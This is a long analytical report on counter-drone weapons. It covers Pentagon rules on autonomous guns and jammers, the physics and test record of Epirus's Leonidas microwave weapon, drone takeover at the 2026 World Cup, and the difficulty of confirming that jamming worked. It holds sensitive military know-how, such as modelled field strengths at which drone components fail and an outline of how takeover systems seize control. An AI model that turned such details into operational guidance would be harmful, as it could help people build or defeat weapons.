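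The relaxed reading is probably correct, given the directive's history. The 2012 version of the exemption listed some forms of electronic attack as an example, so its drafters plainly meant it to cover at least some jamming. That version referred to an older edition of the non-lethal weapons policy, and the 2023 version dropped the example. The change may have narrowed the exemption, but if the department had wanted to start requiring senior review for automatic jammers, it would probably have said so explicitly.

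The answer may not matter for a jammer that protects a base. If a person supervises it and can shut it off, it can use the same exemption as the automatic gun, because that exemption covers any kind of force. The question is harder for a jammer that works alone beside soldiers on foot, as Anduril's advertising for Pulsar-L seems to describe. The exemption may not apply there, because a patrol is not an installation and a soldier watching the battlefield can give the jammer little supervision. Whether that jammer needs senior review could then depend entirely on the cross-reference. The definition of a non-lethal weapon also matters for high-power microwaves, which a later section covers.

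### One approval for a whole flight of drones

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may also attack a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. An operator could presumably select 12 drones flying together as one group, approve an attack on all of them and let the interceptors divide up the targets. At ten seconds per approval, this would take ten seconds instead of the two minutes needed to approve every shot, and the weapon would remain semi-autonomous.

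The group must be a particular one. Permission to attack "any Shahed-136" would not count, because the Department of Defense excludes general classes and specific types of target. Just Security points out that it is unclear how close together the group must stay. Its example is a swarm sent against a formation of enemy tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives, which leaves open whether the swarm should hunt for individual tanks that might have belonged to the formation.

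Drones make this harder because they are small, fast and easy to mistake for one another. If the 12 drones split up behind a hill and 14 come out the other side, the software has to work out which ones the operator approved. The original group may also include a friendly drone on its way home. A single click would then authorize an attack on it along with the rest, after the operator had spent less than a second per drone checking for friendly ones.

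### Where the approval rule comes from

Since the directive permits an automatic gun, any rule that a person must approve each kinetic shot has to come from somewhere else. It could come from the rules of engagement (the orders that tell forces when they may use force), from doctrine (which teaches units how to fight), or from the design of a weapon that cannot fire without a command. The Marine Corps says Anvil needs an operator's command to intercept, but does not say whether that requirement is built into the software or is an order that a commander could change.

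Colonel Pelini may therefore have been right that his office had no authority to remove the human, and wrong only about which document imposed that limit. The department has to reissue the directive to change it, and outsiders can read the new version. But rules of engagement are usually secret, and a commander with the right authority can relax them overnight, so someone who reads only the directive cannot tell whether a particular gun at a particular base needs a person's approval to fire.

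Britain gives commanders similar discretion. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be live supervision or limits set in advance, so a gun that fires automatically within a fixed zone could comply. Like the Pentagon directive, the policy does not require approval of each shot.

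### The argument over definitions

Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having policies for autonomous weapons, but calls it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems they raise. Some of the ethical objections are weaker for drone defences, because the exemptions for automatic guns and jammers cover only materiel targets. The accountability objection still applies, because if an automatic gun hits a crewed aircraft, responsibility could lie with the supervisor who had seconds to react, the commander who switched the gun on or the officials who decided that it did not need a review.

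CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Lattice does, or could do, much of this. An interceptor that waits for an operator's click looks like a simple semi-autonomous weapon if a reviewer examines it alone. But the more consequential judgement, that a detected object is hostile, comes from software that may serve several companies' weapons at once.

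Just Security defends the directive's basic categories and would clarify them, not replace them. This seems right for the interceptor, since there is a real difference between a weapon that waits for a person and one that does not. It is a weaker answer to the point about software. The directive already requires human-machine interfaces that let operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", and the department could cite that requirement to demand tests in which the software recommends wrong targets. But semi-autonomous weapons skip senior review, so the officials who could insist on such tests might never see the weapons.

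### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Department of War still listed the January 2023 text in mid-August, and no replacement appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to the policy.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) criticises earlier bureaucracy and calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, controllable and rigorously tested. A revised directive could therefore widen the exemptions, tighten the testing or do both. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary to warn that a rapid rewrite could put American and allied forces at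 risk. According to his office, one of his six questions was how the new text would prevent autonomous systems from attacking US troops.

A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would put some of these protections into law, including "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require ways for operators to intervene, records of how systems select targets and a central collection of reports on failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also notes that the Pentagon office assigned to test these systems under realistic conditions faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut. Because automatic guns can be exempt from senior review, that office's tests may be the main independent check before anyone relies on the guns.

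Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has been trying to get counter-drone weapons into use faster. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a September memo meant to speed up safety reviews and radio-frequency approvals. A jammer can easily avoid senior review, so frequency approval may be the bigger obstacle to using one.

In a corrected memo dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to employ counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo concerns approvals for buying and fielding equipment, not an operator's decision about a drone overhead. Vincent mentions no equivalent report for systems approved too soon. The Senate committee's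 collection of failures and near misses would provide one if it became law.

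## The Leonidas microwave weapon: soft kill or hard kill

Leonidas is a high-power microwave weapon that Epirus, an American company founded in 2018, sells for use against groups of drones. Like a jammer, it stops drones without hitting them with anything solid, using a radio pulse that disables their electronics. But the drones usually fall and may never fly again, as if someone had shot them. If a rule lets soft kill run automatically but requires a person to approve hard kill, it is unclear whether a person must approve firing Leonidas.

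### How a pulse gets into a drone

A jammer affects only drones that depend on a radio signal, but a microwave weapon can affect almost any electronics because every wire in a radio field picks up some voltage. Small drones have many short wires inside plastic bodies that block very little of the field. Pulses can also enter through sensors, antennas and gaps in the casing, according to *Failure Mechanism of pHEMT in Navigation LNA under UWB EMP*.

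A wire picks up the most voltage when it is about half a wavelength long. *A Multi-physics Simulation Framework for High-power Microwave Counter-unmanned Aerial System Design* (Jafari and Anbarjafari, 2026) models a weapon at 2.45 GHz. At that frequency, half a wavelength is about 6 cm, a common length for the wires that carry signals to a drone's motor controllers. In a field of 300 volts per metre, the model predicts about 45 volts on such a wire, which is more than the 20 to 40 volts at which the thin insulating layer in a typical power transistor breaks down.

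A weaker pulse causes only a brief upset. *Experimental Study on the Coupling Mechanism of Sensors* describes work by G. Lubkowski in which pulses disturbed a drone's accelerometer and made its motor speeds vary rapidly. A stronger pulse can cause latch-up, in which an unwanted current path forms inside a chip and remains until the power is cut. Restarting the drone clears the fault if the chip has not overheated. Burnout, the most severe effect, occurs when the voltage breaks through a transistor's insulation or the current melts part of the chip. The drone then needs new parts.

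Distance strongly affects which of these happens. As the beam spreads, its power per square metre falls with the square of the distance, so a drone twice as far away receives a quarter as much. The field strength, which determines the voltage in the drone's wires, falls by half. In the model, a 25-kilowatt transmitter with a 60 cm dish produces 495 volts per metre at 20 metres and 247 at 40 metres.

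Jafari and Anbarjafari also estimate, from published experiments, the field at which each component has an even chance of failing. The estimates are 150 volts per metre for the satellite-navigation receiver to burn out, 250 for the flight controller to latch up and 300 for the motor controllers to burn out. At 20 metres, all of them would probably fail. At 40 metres, the navigation receiver would probably burn out and the flight controller would have a roughly even chance of latching up, but the motor controllers would probably survive.

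These figures assume that the drone's wires line up well with the field. When aim, wire length and orientation varied randomly, the simulated weapon stopped 51% of drones at 20 metres and 13% at 40 metres. The core of the simulation code uses only the motor controllers' threshold. Many of the drones counted as survivors would probably have lost satellite navigation.

More power extends the range. If the same dish transmits short pulses of 500 kilowatts, the field at 40 metres rises to about 1,100 volts per metre, far above every threshold in the model. Shielding protects the drone. *Uncertainty-Aware Performance Modeling of High-Power Microwave Counter-UAV Engagements* (Khalil, Wang and Choi, 2025) used a separate model and found that making a drone ten times harder to upset cut the chance of success per pulse from about 40% to almost nothing. The trend is believable, but the absolute numbers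 are not, because even the lower threshold in that model is a tenth of all the energy in the transmitted pulse, and a small drone a kilometre away would intercept far less than that.

Epirus does not disclose Leonidas's operating parameters, so outsiders cannot calculate which effect it has at a given distance.

### The 49-drone demonstration

Epirus's best-known demonstration of Leonidas took place on 26 August 2025 at Camp Atterbury, a military training site in Indiana. According to Epirus (2025), Leonidas disabled all 61 drones that flew against it, including 49 with a single pulse. The company ran the event and invited the audience, which included US officials and representatives of nine allied countries. *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025), by Axios, the only news outlet present, also reports that all 49 quadcopters went down at once.

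There is little reason to doubt that the drones fell, but Epirus reported only how many. Its release does not give their distance or spacing, how strong the microwave field was when it reached them, or whether any would have worked again after a restart. Epirus says it kept within the site's range restrictions and arranged the event for people to watch, so the drones may have been fairly close. The weapon was a first-generation unit from 2022, and the company expects its newer version to have more than twice the range.

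The score of 61 out of 61 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A single pulse hit the 49 drones, so they count as one test of the weapon, although a demanding one. Epirus describes seven engagements in the whole programme. A weapon that worked only 75% of the time would still have about a 13% chance of succeeding in all seven. Jafari and Anbarjafari nevertheless cite the result, with the wrong year, as validation of the technology.

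The Pentagon's counter-drone office ran an earlier test at Yuma Proving Ground, with less favorable results. Epirus, Leonardo DRS and Raytheon all brought microwave weapons and had varying degrees of success, according to Defense Daily's *In Recent DoD Counter-Drone Demo With HPM Systems*.

### Soldiers try the weapons

The US Army received four Leonidas prototypes in 2024 and planned to send some to the Middle East (Breaking Defense, *CENTCOM bound*, 2024). In April 2025, soldiers tested the weapon during a live-fire exercise in the Philippines (Sandall, *U.S. Army conducts live-fire test of High-Powered Microwave*, 2025). An Army officer said afterwards that the soldiers had shown they could defeat drone swarms in a tropical environment.

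By May 2026, an Epirus official was describing six Leonidas units as "fielded" with the Army, two of them second-generation (JED's *General Dynamics demonstrates Leonidas C-UAS capability on AGV* (2026)). "Fielded" may be too strong a word, since the Army ordered the two newer units for test events, according to TWZ's *Army Puts $43M Bet On Next Gen Leonidas High Power Microwave*. There appears to be no public report of Leonidas stopping a hostile drone in combat.

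Britain's equivalent, developed by a group of companies led by Thales, has been through similar trials. At a range in Wales, soldiers brought down two swarms in a single engagement and more than 100 drones across all the trials, according to *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*, an account by DE&S, the Defence Ministry's purchasing arm. Each swarm had eight drones (Army Recognition's *How UK is preparing for drone warfare with its RapidDestroyer microwave weapon*). DE&S gives the weapon's reach as up to one kilometre.

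In April 2026, Thales brought down another 80 quadcopters with an upgraded version, but one at a time. Barton (2026), in *Thales tests RapidDestroyer radio frequency weapon against quadcopters*, adds that the drones weighed one kilogram each and that the Ministry of Defence had not bought the weapon. These results support the claim that microwaves can reliably bring down small quadcopters at some distance, but they provide much less evidence about larger or shielded drones.

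In October 2026, the Pentagon chose Leonidas and three lasers for a one-year pilot at US bases, in which service members will operate the weapons themselves (Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*). Brigadier General Matt Ross, who runs the pilot, says that the science works but that the military still needs procedures for using these weapons without disrupting a base's critical functions (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military to host directed energy 'shoot-off' amid governmentwide counter-drone push*). Those procedures will have to specify who may authorize a pulse, and the terms "soft kill" and "hard kill" will not help much in deciding that.

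### Engineers disagree about the label

Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Drone Equation*, an article supplied by the Swedish defence company Saab, lists microwaves as soft kill alongside jamming. *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (Tao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists them as hard kill alongside lasers and nets. Manufacturers also disagree. Thales' *What are Radio Frequency Directed Energy Weapons?* calls the British weapon "a hard-kill mechanism", while Epirus markets Leonidas under electronic warfare.

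Grouping microwaves with jamming can lead to mistakes. The Saab article warns that electronic warfare has limits against drones that fly without a continuous data link, which is true of jamming but not of microwaves. Army Recognition's *U.S. Demonstrates Microwave Weapon Defeating Fiber-Optic FPV Drones* (2026) uses footage released by Epirus to describe a December 2025 test in which Leonidas disabled a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

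Most of the disagreement comes from people using different criteria. Four are worth trying on Leonidas, because each implies a different approval rule.

### Four criteria

Whether a weapon physically touches the drone is easy to judge, but it has little to do with how much harm a mistaken shot would cause. A laser can burn through the airframe without touching it with anything solid, and a net may catch a drone and leave it intact. If hard kill means physical contact, Leonidas is soft kill and could fire automatically.

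Reversibility is closer to what people usually mean when they call jamming mild. The Pentagon's non-lethal weapons policy also calls for "relatively reversible effects", according to FAS's *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives*. Whether Leonidas's effects are reversible depends on the microwave field at each drone and how well the drone is shielded, and an operator facing an unfamiliar drone knows neither. A cautious rule would assume burnout and require a person's approval. Reversibility also affects whether an automatic microwave weapon could use the Pentagon directive's exemption for non-lethal force.

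Even a reversible fault can destroy a drone in flight. If a pulse latched up the flight controller of a quadcopter at a height of 100 metres, the quadcopter would hit the ground in about 4.5 seconds without air resistance, probably before anyone or anything restarted the controller. The electronics might still work after the crash.

A drone disabled by Leonidas falls much as one hit by a gun does, so someone has to know what is underneath. Epirus says that it dropped one drone inside a safe zone chosen beforehand. It could do this by timing the pulse, but *Review of Intentional Electromagnetic Interference on UAV Sensor Modules and Experimental Study* explains that high-power interference cannot steer a drone in a desired way. At 45 miles per hour, the falling quadcopter could travel up to 90 metres before it landed. Scanlon notes that microwaves leave no unexploded ordnance on the ground,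 but a bomb carried by the drone might still land unexploded. A commander could deal with much of this risk in advance by marking the areas over which the weapon may fire.

The fourth criterion is the risk to other people's electronics. Epirus advertises that Leonidas works on electronic threats "beyond just drones", and its pulses would hit a police radio in the beam as well as a threat. The beam in Jafari and Anbarjafari's model is 7.5 metres wide at a range of 30 metres and would be about 250 metres wide at one kilometre. The field there would be much weaker, at about 10 volts per metre, which is far below the model's burnout thresholds but might still briefly interfere with an aircraft's instruments.

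Defence and aviation officials held a joint demonstration at White Sands Missile Range and found that directed-energy systems did not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft, according to a summary by Unmanned Airspace. The summary covers the systems as a group, although lasers and microwaves would endanger an aircraft in different ways.

On this criterion, the weapon must not fire while anything that matters is in the beam. Software could enforce this rule faster than a person by blocking the pulse whenever a known aircraft enters the beam. Jafari and Anbarjafari recommend a similar automatic cut-off to protect people. If their 25-kilowatt weapon transmitted continuously, anyone in its main beam would have to stay at least 161 metres away. But a cut-off cannot protect a helicopter that the sensors have missed or mislabelled.

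The same criteria give mixed results for other effectors too:

| Effector | Solid contact? | Lasting damage? | Drone afterwards | Main risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-link jammer | No | Not from the signal itself | Lands, hovers, returns or continues | Loss of radio links nearby |
| Net | Yes | Sometimes | Captured or falls | Collision or falling drone |
| Laser | No | Usually | Usually falls | Aircraft behind the target |
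| Microwave weapon | No | Depends on range, power and shielding | Usually falls | Electronics in the beam |
| Gun | Yes | Usually | Usually falls | Stray rounds and debris |

The last two columns are the best guide to approval because they describe how a mistake could hurt someone. By that standard, Leonidas belongs with hard kill when it fires over people or near aircraft. The case for letting it fire automatically is better over an empty range with closed airspace, but this is also true of a gun.

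### Approving a beam instead of a target

An operator normally approves an attack on a particular drone. In the Philippines, the microwave operators used a neighbouring system's camera to positively identify their target, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army, Philippine Air Force test counter-drone systems at Balikatan 2025*. Individual approval works well for one drone, but at ten seconds each, approving 49 would take more than eight minutes.

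A wide beam doesn't allow a separate decision about each drone, even if the operator has more time. Suppose 12 hostile drones approach and a friendly one is flying home among them. An operator with interceptors could approve the 12 targets and leave out the friendly drone. If a beam covers all 13, the operator can spare the friendly drone only by withholding the pulse. The Pentagon directive lets an operator select a particular group of targets, but the pulse would still hit anything else in the beam, including objects that nobody has detected.

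Leonidas can sometimes single out a target. At Epirus's Camp Atterbury demonstration, an audience member chose one of two drones flying close together, and the weapon disabled it without affecting the other. Whether it can do this depends on the drones' spacing and the beam's width. In Jafari and Anbarjafari's model, the beam could separate two drones ten metres apart at a range of 30 metres, but at 100 metres it would be 25 metres wide and would cover both. Leonidas may have a narrower beam, but disabling drones one at a time gives up the ability to stop a whole swarm at once, which is the main reason to buy it.

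An operator can realistically approve firing only into a region of air for a short time. The operator would have to judge that the region contains a real attack, that no friendly aircraft is inside it and that the ground below is clear. This is harder than identifying one hostile drone, and a good camera picture of one drone isn't enough to settle it. The operator may also not be nearby. General Dynamics has shown Leonidas on an uncrewed ground vehicle, which would need either a remote operator or advance permission to fire.

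## Taking over drones at the 2026 World Cup

Between 11 June and 19 July 2026, the United States hosted 78 World Cup matches in 11 cities. Security teams had to stop drones near full stadiums without dropping anything on the crowd. A gun or a microwave weapon would have brought the drone down on the crowd, and a jammer could have disrupted police radios without controlling where the drone landed. Cyber takeover, which puts the defender in control of the drone, seemed likely to avoid both problems.

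### From recognition to landing

A takeover system first picks up the messages exchanged by a drone and its controller. The format of these messages, called a protocol, varies between manufacturers and models. The system compares the messages with a library of protocols that its engineers have already studied. If it finds a match, it sends messages that take control from the pilot, then directs the drone to a landing point chosen by the defender.

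Shortly before the tournament, the FBI demonstrated a drone takeover to reporters at a stadium in Alabama. Operators about a mile away tracked a drone flying from a car park towards the pitch and took control of it, according to DroneXL's *FBI Counter-Drone Force For World Cup 2026 Will Run Just 60 Officers* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The FBI presumably chose the drone, so the demonstration is weak evidence that operators could take over an unfamiliar one.

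Takeover requires a radio link that the defender can understand and imitate. Strong encryption can prevent this, because the drone rejects commands from anyone without the right secret key. A home-built drone with an unusual radio may not be in the system's signal library, and engineers are unlikely to add it during an attack that lasts a minute or two. A fibre-optic drone, or one following a stored route without transmitting, has no radio link to take over. A takeover can also fail halfway, cutting off the pilot without gaining control, in which case the drone will probably respond as it would to jamming.

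### What the FBI's 300 drones were

On 22 June, a week and a half into the tournament, the FBI confirmed a count of more than 300 drones. The Washington Examiner's *FBI reports over 300 drone incursions during World Cup matches* (2026) calls them "incursions" in the headline but "intercepted" in the text, though the two terms mean different things. Local FBI offices gave the newspaper counts of seizures, including 42 in Philadelphia and 34 in Los Angeles. Two days later, ABC7 Los Angeles' *More than 300 drones have been seized since start of World Cup* (2026) reported that federal agencies had seized the drones both in the air and from their operators. The figure therefore counts confiscated drones, not detections, but it doesn't show how many were stopped in flight.

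Officials later gave separate counts for detections, seizures and "mitigations", their word for acting against a drone to end the threat from it.

| Period | Sites | Detected | Mitigated | Seized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–16 June | Eight venues | 145 | 55 | 39 |
| To 22 June | All US sites | – | – | Over 300 |
| To 30 June | All US sites | 1,139 | Over 300 | Over 500 |
| To 15 July | All US sites | Nearly 1,600 | – | – |
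| Whole tournament | All US sites | – | – | Over 700 |

AVweb's *World Cup Drone Violations Draw Federal Response* reports the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) figures in the first row. Even if all 39 seized drones were among the 55 the teams mitigated, 16 mitigated drones got away or came down where nobody collected them. A successful takeover should normally end with the defender recovering the drone, so some of those 16 were probably jammed or flown away by their pilots.

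By the end of June, seizures had come to outnumber mitigations. IANS's *Global police network counters drone threats* reports that officials at a briefing gave totals of over 300 mitigations and over 500 seizures. If the two counts covered the same operations, agents must have seized roughly 200 drones without mitigating them first, and possibly many more. Most likely, officers found the pilots. The FBI, which seized 59 drones in Los Angeles over the tournament, said that agents there quickly located pilots on the ground, who were cited and had to hand over their drones (ABC7 Los Angeles' *59 drones were seized by authorities in LA during World Cup* (2026)).

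FBI Director Kash Patel said "we took down over 700 drones" in a U.S. Department of Transportation release, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026), which also describes the 700 as seizures. Those drones were fewer than half of the nearly 1,600 illegal drones the FBI had detected by 15 July, according to Police1's *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (2026).

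### Mostly people who wanted a video

No agency seems to have published how many flights were careless and how many were hostile, but the available descriptions all suggest that most were careless. DroneDJ's *1,100 drones challenge FIFA World Cup security, 500 already seized* (2026) reports that nearly all the drones confiscated by early July were ordinary hobbyist models. Officials suggested that most pilots had failed to check the restrictions or underestimated how strictly police would enforce them. CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* concludes that very few of the pilots were malicious. Retired colonel Bill Edwards, who works in operational security, called them "careless and clueless" in an interview with ABC7.

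Patel said that some flights were a "borderline nuisance" and others had "criminal intentions", but that his teams could not take the time to tell them apart. "If you're in the space, we're going to take you down," he said, as quoted in Route Fifty's *How the World Cup became a 'forcing function' for drone security* (2026).

Under that policy, an operator only had to decide whether a drone had permission to be there, not whether it was hostile. Permission is much easier to check, and software can do it by comparing the drone's serial number with a list. The policy is tolerable only if the response is mild, because a lack of permission would be too little reason for police to fire a gun near a stadium.

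This mix of drones also made takeover easier, because makers of takeover systems are most likely to have popular consumer models in their libraries. Someone planning an attack can choose a drone that isn't in the library, so a good record against hobbyists would be weak evidence that takeover could stop an attacker.

### Equipment at the stadiums

Officials did not disclose how they stopped the drones. Andrew Giuliani, who ran the White House's World Cup task force, said only that teams had mitigated more than 300 without using force, DroneDJ reports. That description would fit takeover or jamming, and perhaps also cases in which a pilot landed when told to.

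The equipment cities and agencies acquired is better documented. Federal grants paid for drone-catching nets and takeover devices, according to the magazine Flying. D-Fend Solutions, which makes a takeover system called EnforceAir, claims that more than 20 public safety agencies used it (SecurityInfoWatch's *D-Fend Solutions Details EnforceAir Deployment During 2026 FIFA World Cup*). Its competitor Sentrycs said it expected to have its own takeover system at most match venues. D-Fend also released praise from two police officers in Georgia, but the comments quoted by Route Fifty are general and don't include the number of drones landed.

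Kansas City police also had radio guns that jam a drone's signals and force it to land, according to Axios' *How law enforcement is stopping drones at the World Cup* (2026), and Good Morning America lists jamming among the tournament's counter-drone capabilities. The official totals do not separate jamming from takeover, so takeover should not be credited with all 300 mitigations, and even less with the 700 seizures.

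### Who could give the order

The FBI commanded counter-drone operations in Los Angeles, Miami and New York, and DHS agencies commanded them in the other eight cities. About 60 state and local officers had qualified to operate the equipment through a two-week FBI course. CSIS reports that they began the tournament as temporary federal officers, who could act only under federal supervision, and that rules giving local forces their own authority took effect on 1 July. Until then, a local officer could operate the equipment while someone else decided whether to use it. Local officers could not use kinetic weapons at all, according to DroneXL.

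Murray (2026), in *One day protecting the World Cup*, gives the clearest account of how a team decides to respond to a drone. She describes a Coast Guard team at Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara, California, whose mission commander was Petty Officer Coby Sisco. He worked through a "decision tree": confirm the track, check whether the Federal Aviation Administration had approved the drone, assess the threat, coordinate with officers on the ground and choose a response.

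At the match between the United States and Bosnia-Herzegovina on 1 July, the first drone the team detected was on the approved list, so they left it alone. A system that took over every drone in the zone would have landed one that had permission to fly.

At an earlier match, a drone headed straight for the stadium. Police drove towards it with their emergency lights on while Sisco "kept the suspicious UAS away from the stadium". Murray does not explain how Sisco did this. Steering a drone away is a natural use of takeover, but jamming might also have stopped it. Within four minutes, officers found the pilot, who wanted a video of the match.

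Some defenders expected to have less than four minutes. CSIS reports that officials put their decision window at roughly 90 seconds from detection. A drone flying at 45 miles per hour covers just over a mile in that time. The no-fly zones extended three and a half miles from the stadiums, so a drone detected at the edge would have taken nearly five minutes to arrive at that speed. A 90-second window makes sense if the drone is launched from a nearby street.

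The Coast Guard had an interceptor in case everything else failed. DHS bought a $1 million DroneHunter, which catches a drone in a net and tows it away, for each World Cup stadium. Chief Petty Officer Jason Garrett, who was responsible for launching the one in Santa Clara, told Murray he hoped never to use it because it would be flying over people.

### Takeover against the alternatives

Makers of takeover systems mainly argue that the defender keeps control of the drone until it lands. In *Soft-Kill vs Hard-Kill Counter-Drone Technology Trade-Offs*, written for his employer, D-Fend, Acosta (2025) lists drawbacks for guns, lasers, jamming and spoofing but none for takeover. A fairer comparison would include takeover's dependence on recognising the drone. It would also include nets, which share some of takeover's advantages.

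| Method | Who or what sets the landing place? | Evidence | Effect on other radio users | Needs to know the drone's protocol? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Defender | Usually intact | Small, according to makers | Yes |
| Jamming | Drone's settings, or chance | Intact if it lands safely and someone finds it | Can be severe | Often not |
| Gun or laser | Where the drone falls | Often damaged | Little or none | No |
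| Net and tow | Defender, if the catch succeeds | Usually intact | Little | No |

Where a drone lands depends on how it is stopped. For the US Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Redesigning the Counter Unmanned Systems Architecture*, Thiessen (2022) cut the control link of a small commercial drone as it approached a mock target. The drone stopped 80 metres short, hovered, flew back towards its launch point and landed where it had last been in contact with its controller. That was a good result in a field test, but at a stadium the point of last contact could be above the crowd.

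Takeover also preserves evidence, such as flight logs and ownership records, that a crash might destroy. But investigators usually learn more from the pilot. In *FBI, DHS Take On the Challenge of Building Counter-UAS System* (Magill, 2026), the FBI's counter-drone chief, Michael Torphy, explained that the bureau sent teams of two or three officers to interview pilots and work out whether they were a threat. Landing a drone somewhere convenient for the police doesn't necessarily lead them to its owner, whereas a jammed drone that flies home might if officers can follow it.

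The evidence on radio disturbance is weaker. D-Fend's chief executive said that its technology stopped drones without disrupting matches or vital communications. This is plausible because a takeover system needs to reach one drone instead of jamming a whole frequency band, but the company provided no measurements to support it. Takeover and jamming are also less distinct than the marketing suggests. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) lists takeover attempts among the consequences of "deceptive" jamming, while D-Fend calls takeover "non-jamming" in its guide in Defense Advancement. According to CSIS, DHS warned before the tournament that different agencies' counter-drone systems could interfere with each other.

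### A middle tier for takeover

D-Fend also claims in its guide that takeover can run automatically. It is harder to decide whether it should using the usual labels of soft kill and hard kill. Takeover is milder than most soft kill, which suggests that it needs less approval than jamming. But a defender who takes over a drone becomes its pilot, so the defender, rather than the hobbyist who launched it, is flying it if it hits a cable or a spectator on the way down.

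A defender who takes over a drone may also know less about its flight than the original pilot did. The defender may not see trees between the drone and the landing point, or know how much battery is left. If the drone carries a bomb, a successful takeover brings the bomb to the place the defender chose. Several drones sent to the same spot could collide.

The best argument for a separate approval tier is that a commander can deal with many of these problems before the first drone arrives. The commander could choose landing points away from people, check the routes to them, close the surrounding ground and put a bomb squad nearby. Software could then take over a drone without further approval if it was inside the closed zone, was not on the approved list and was a model that testers had already landed safely with that system. A supervisor would watch and could cancel the landing or choose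 a different landing point.

If any condition failed, the system would have to ask a person. It should also have to ask if the drone stopped obeying halfway, because permission for a controlled landing should not become permission to jam. Torphy's principle that countermeasures should be "commensurate to the threat" would support such a tier, though he did not propose one. By contrast, the Pentagon's autonomy directive exempts cyber tools from its rules. Federal law, covered in a later section, determines who may use them over American cities.

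The World Cup gave little reason to remove the person from the decision. Nearly 1,600 detections in 35 days across 11 cities is about four per city per day. They probably bunched around matches, but the workload still looks manageable for a trained team. Brock Whorton, a Coast Guard watch commander, told Murray that he used to feel he had to rush whenever a drone went up, but learned from experience that "you have time to make decisions".

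With that much time, the teams could try something gentler than takeover. In another FBI drill in Alabama, a loudspeaker ordered the pilot of a hovering drone to land, and the drone flew away moments later. A pre-approved takeover would be more useful at a site with dozens of careless flights an hour. There, it could free operators to concentrate on the drones the system failed to recognise, which would be the most likely to need a net or a gun.

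## Checking whether jamming worked: US test rules and Ukraine's "lost" drones

A successful takeover lands the drone where the defender chose, and a gun that hits its target usually leaves wreckage. Jamming may leave no such proof, because an unjammed drone can also hover, drift, land, turn for home or fly on. The crew still has to decide, often within seconds, whether to leave the drone alone or ask for permission to fire.

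Watling and Bronk distinguish physical destruction from a "mission kill", which leaves the drone intact but unable to do its job. Jamming normally aims for a mission kill, so the crew has to know what the drone's job was to judge whether jamming worked. A drone carrying a bomb has failed if it never reaches its target. A drone sent to photograph a base may lose its video link but keep recording to a memory card, in which case it succeeds if it gets home, and jamming may cause it to fly back.

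### Four signs and how they mislead

A change of track is the easiest sign to see on radar that jamming worked. If a drone flying straight at the base stops or turns away just after the jammer starts, the jammer probably caused it. But pilots also stop to look around, and preprogrammed routes can include turns. In the field test from the previous section, a drone that lost its control link hovered before flying home, and while hovering it would have looked much like a drone whose pilot was choosing a target. A drone that turns for home may also come back toward the base, because its pilot can regain control once it leaves the jammer's range.

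Loss of signal is harder to interpret. Dominicus explains that many counter-drone systems detect the radio link between a drone and its pilot, then jam or manipulate that same link. When the signal disappears, a system with no other sensor can no longer locate the drone. The drone may have crashed, or its pilot may have moved the link to a 5G phone network, which Dominicus notes would hide it among other users' signals. A drone can also stop transmitting on purpose. In Ukrainian News' *Mobile fire groups currently unable to reach and shoot down enemy drones*, Yurii Ihnat, a former spokesman for Ukraine's Air Force, described drones that switch off their navigation system, keep flying towards Kyiv, then switch it on again and transmit what they have found.

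Many attacks end in a dive, so a descent is weaker evidence that jamming worked than it may seem. A low-flying drone can also disappear from radar behind trees or a hill. Its track may then look the same as that of a crashed drone, because both lose height and then stop.

A camera can confirm that jamming worked if it shows wreckage or a drone tumbling out of control. If it shows an intact drone in steady flight, the crew can't tell from the picture whether the pilot still has control. Fog, darkness or distance may hide the drone, and a camera zoomed in on one drone can't watch the others.

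The crew can wait for a clearer sign, but a drone flying at 140 miles per hour covers about 1,250 metres in 20 seconds, which is most of the range of the gun described earlier.

### How often a "defeated" mark is wrong

Suppose that jamming works against 70% of drones. The software marks a drone as defeated in 90% of the cases where jamming worked, but also in 20% of the cases where it failed. These numbers are invented, but they show how the errors combine. For every 100 drones, the results would be:

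| | Marked defeated | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming worked | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Jamming failed | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

Six of the 69 drones marked as defeated are still coming. By Bayes' rule, the chance that jamming has failed against a marked drone is:

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.06 ÷ 0.69, or about 9%.

That may be acceptable for one drone, but in a raid of 12, the chance that the software wrongly marks at least one as defeated is about 52%, if the errors are independent.

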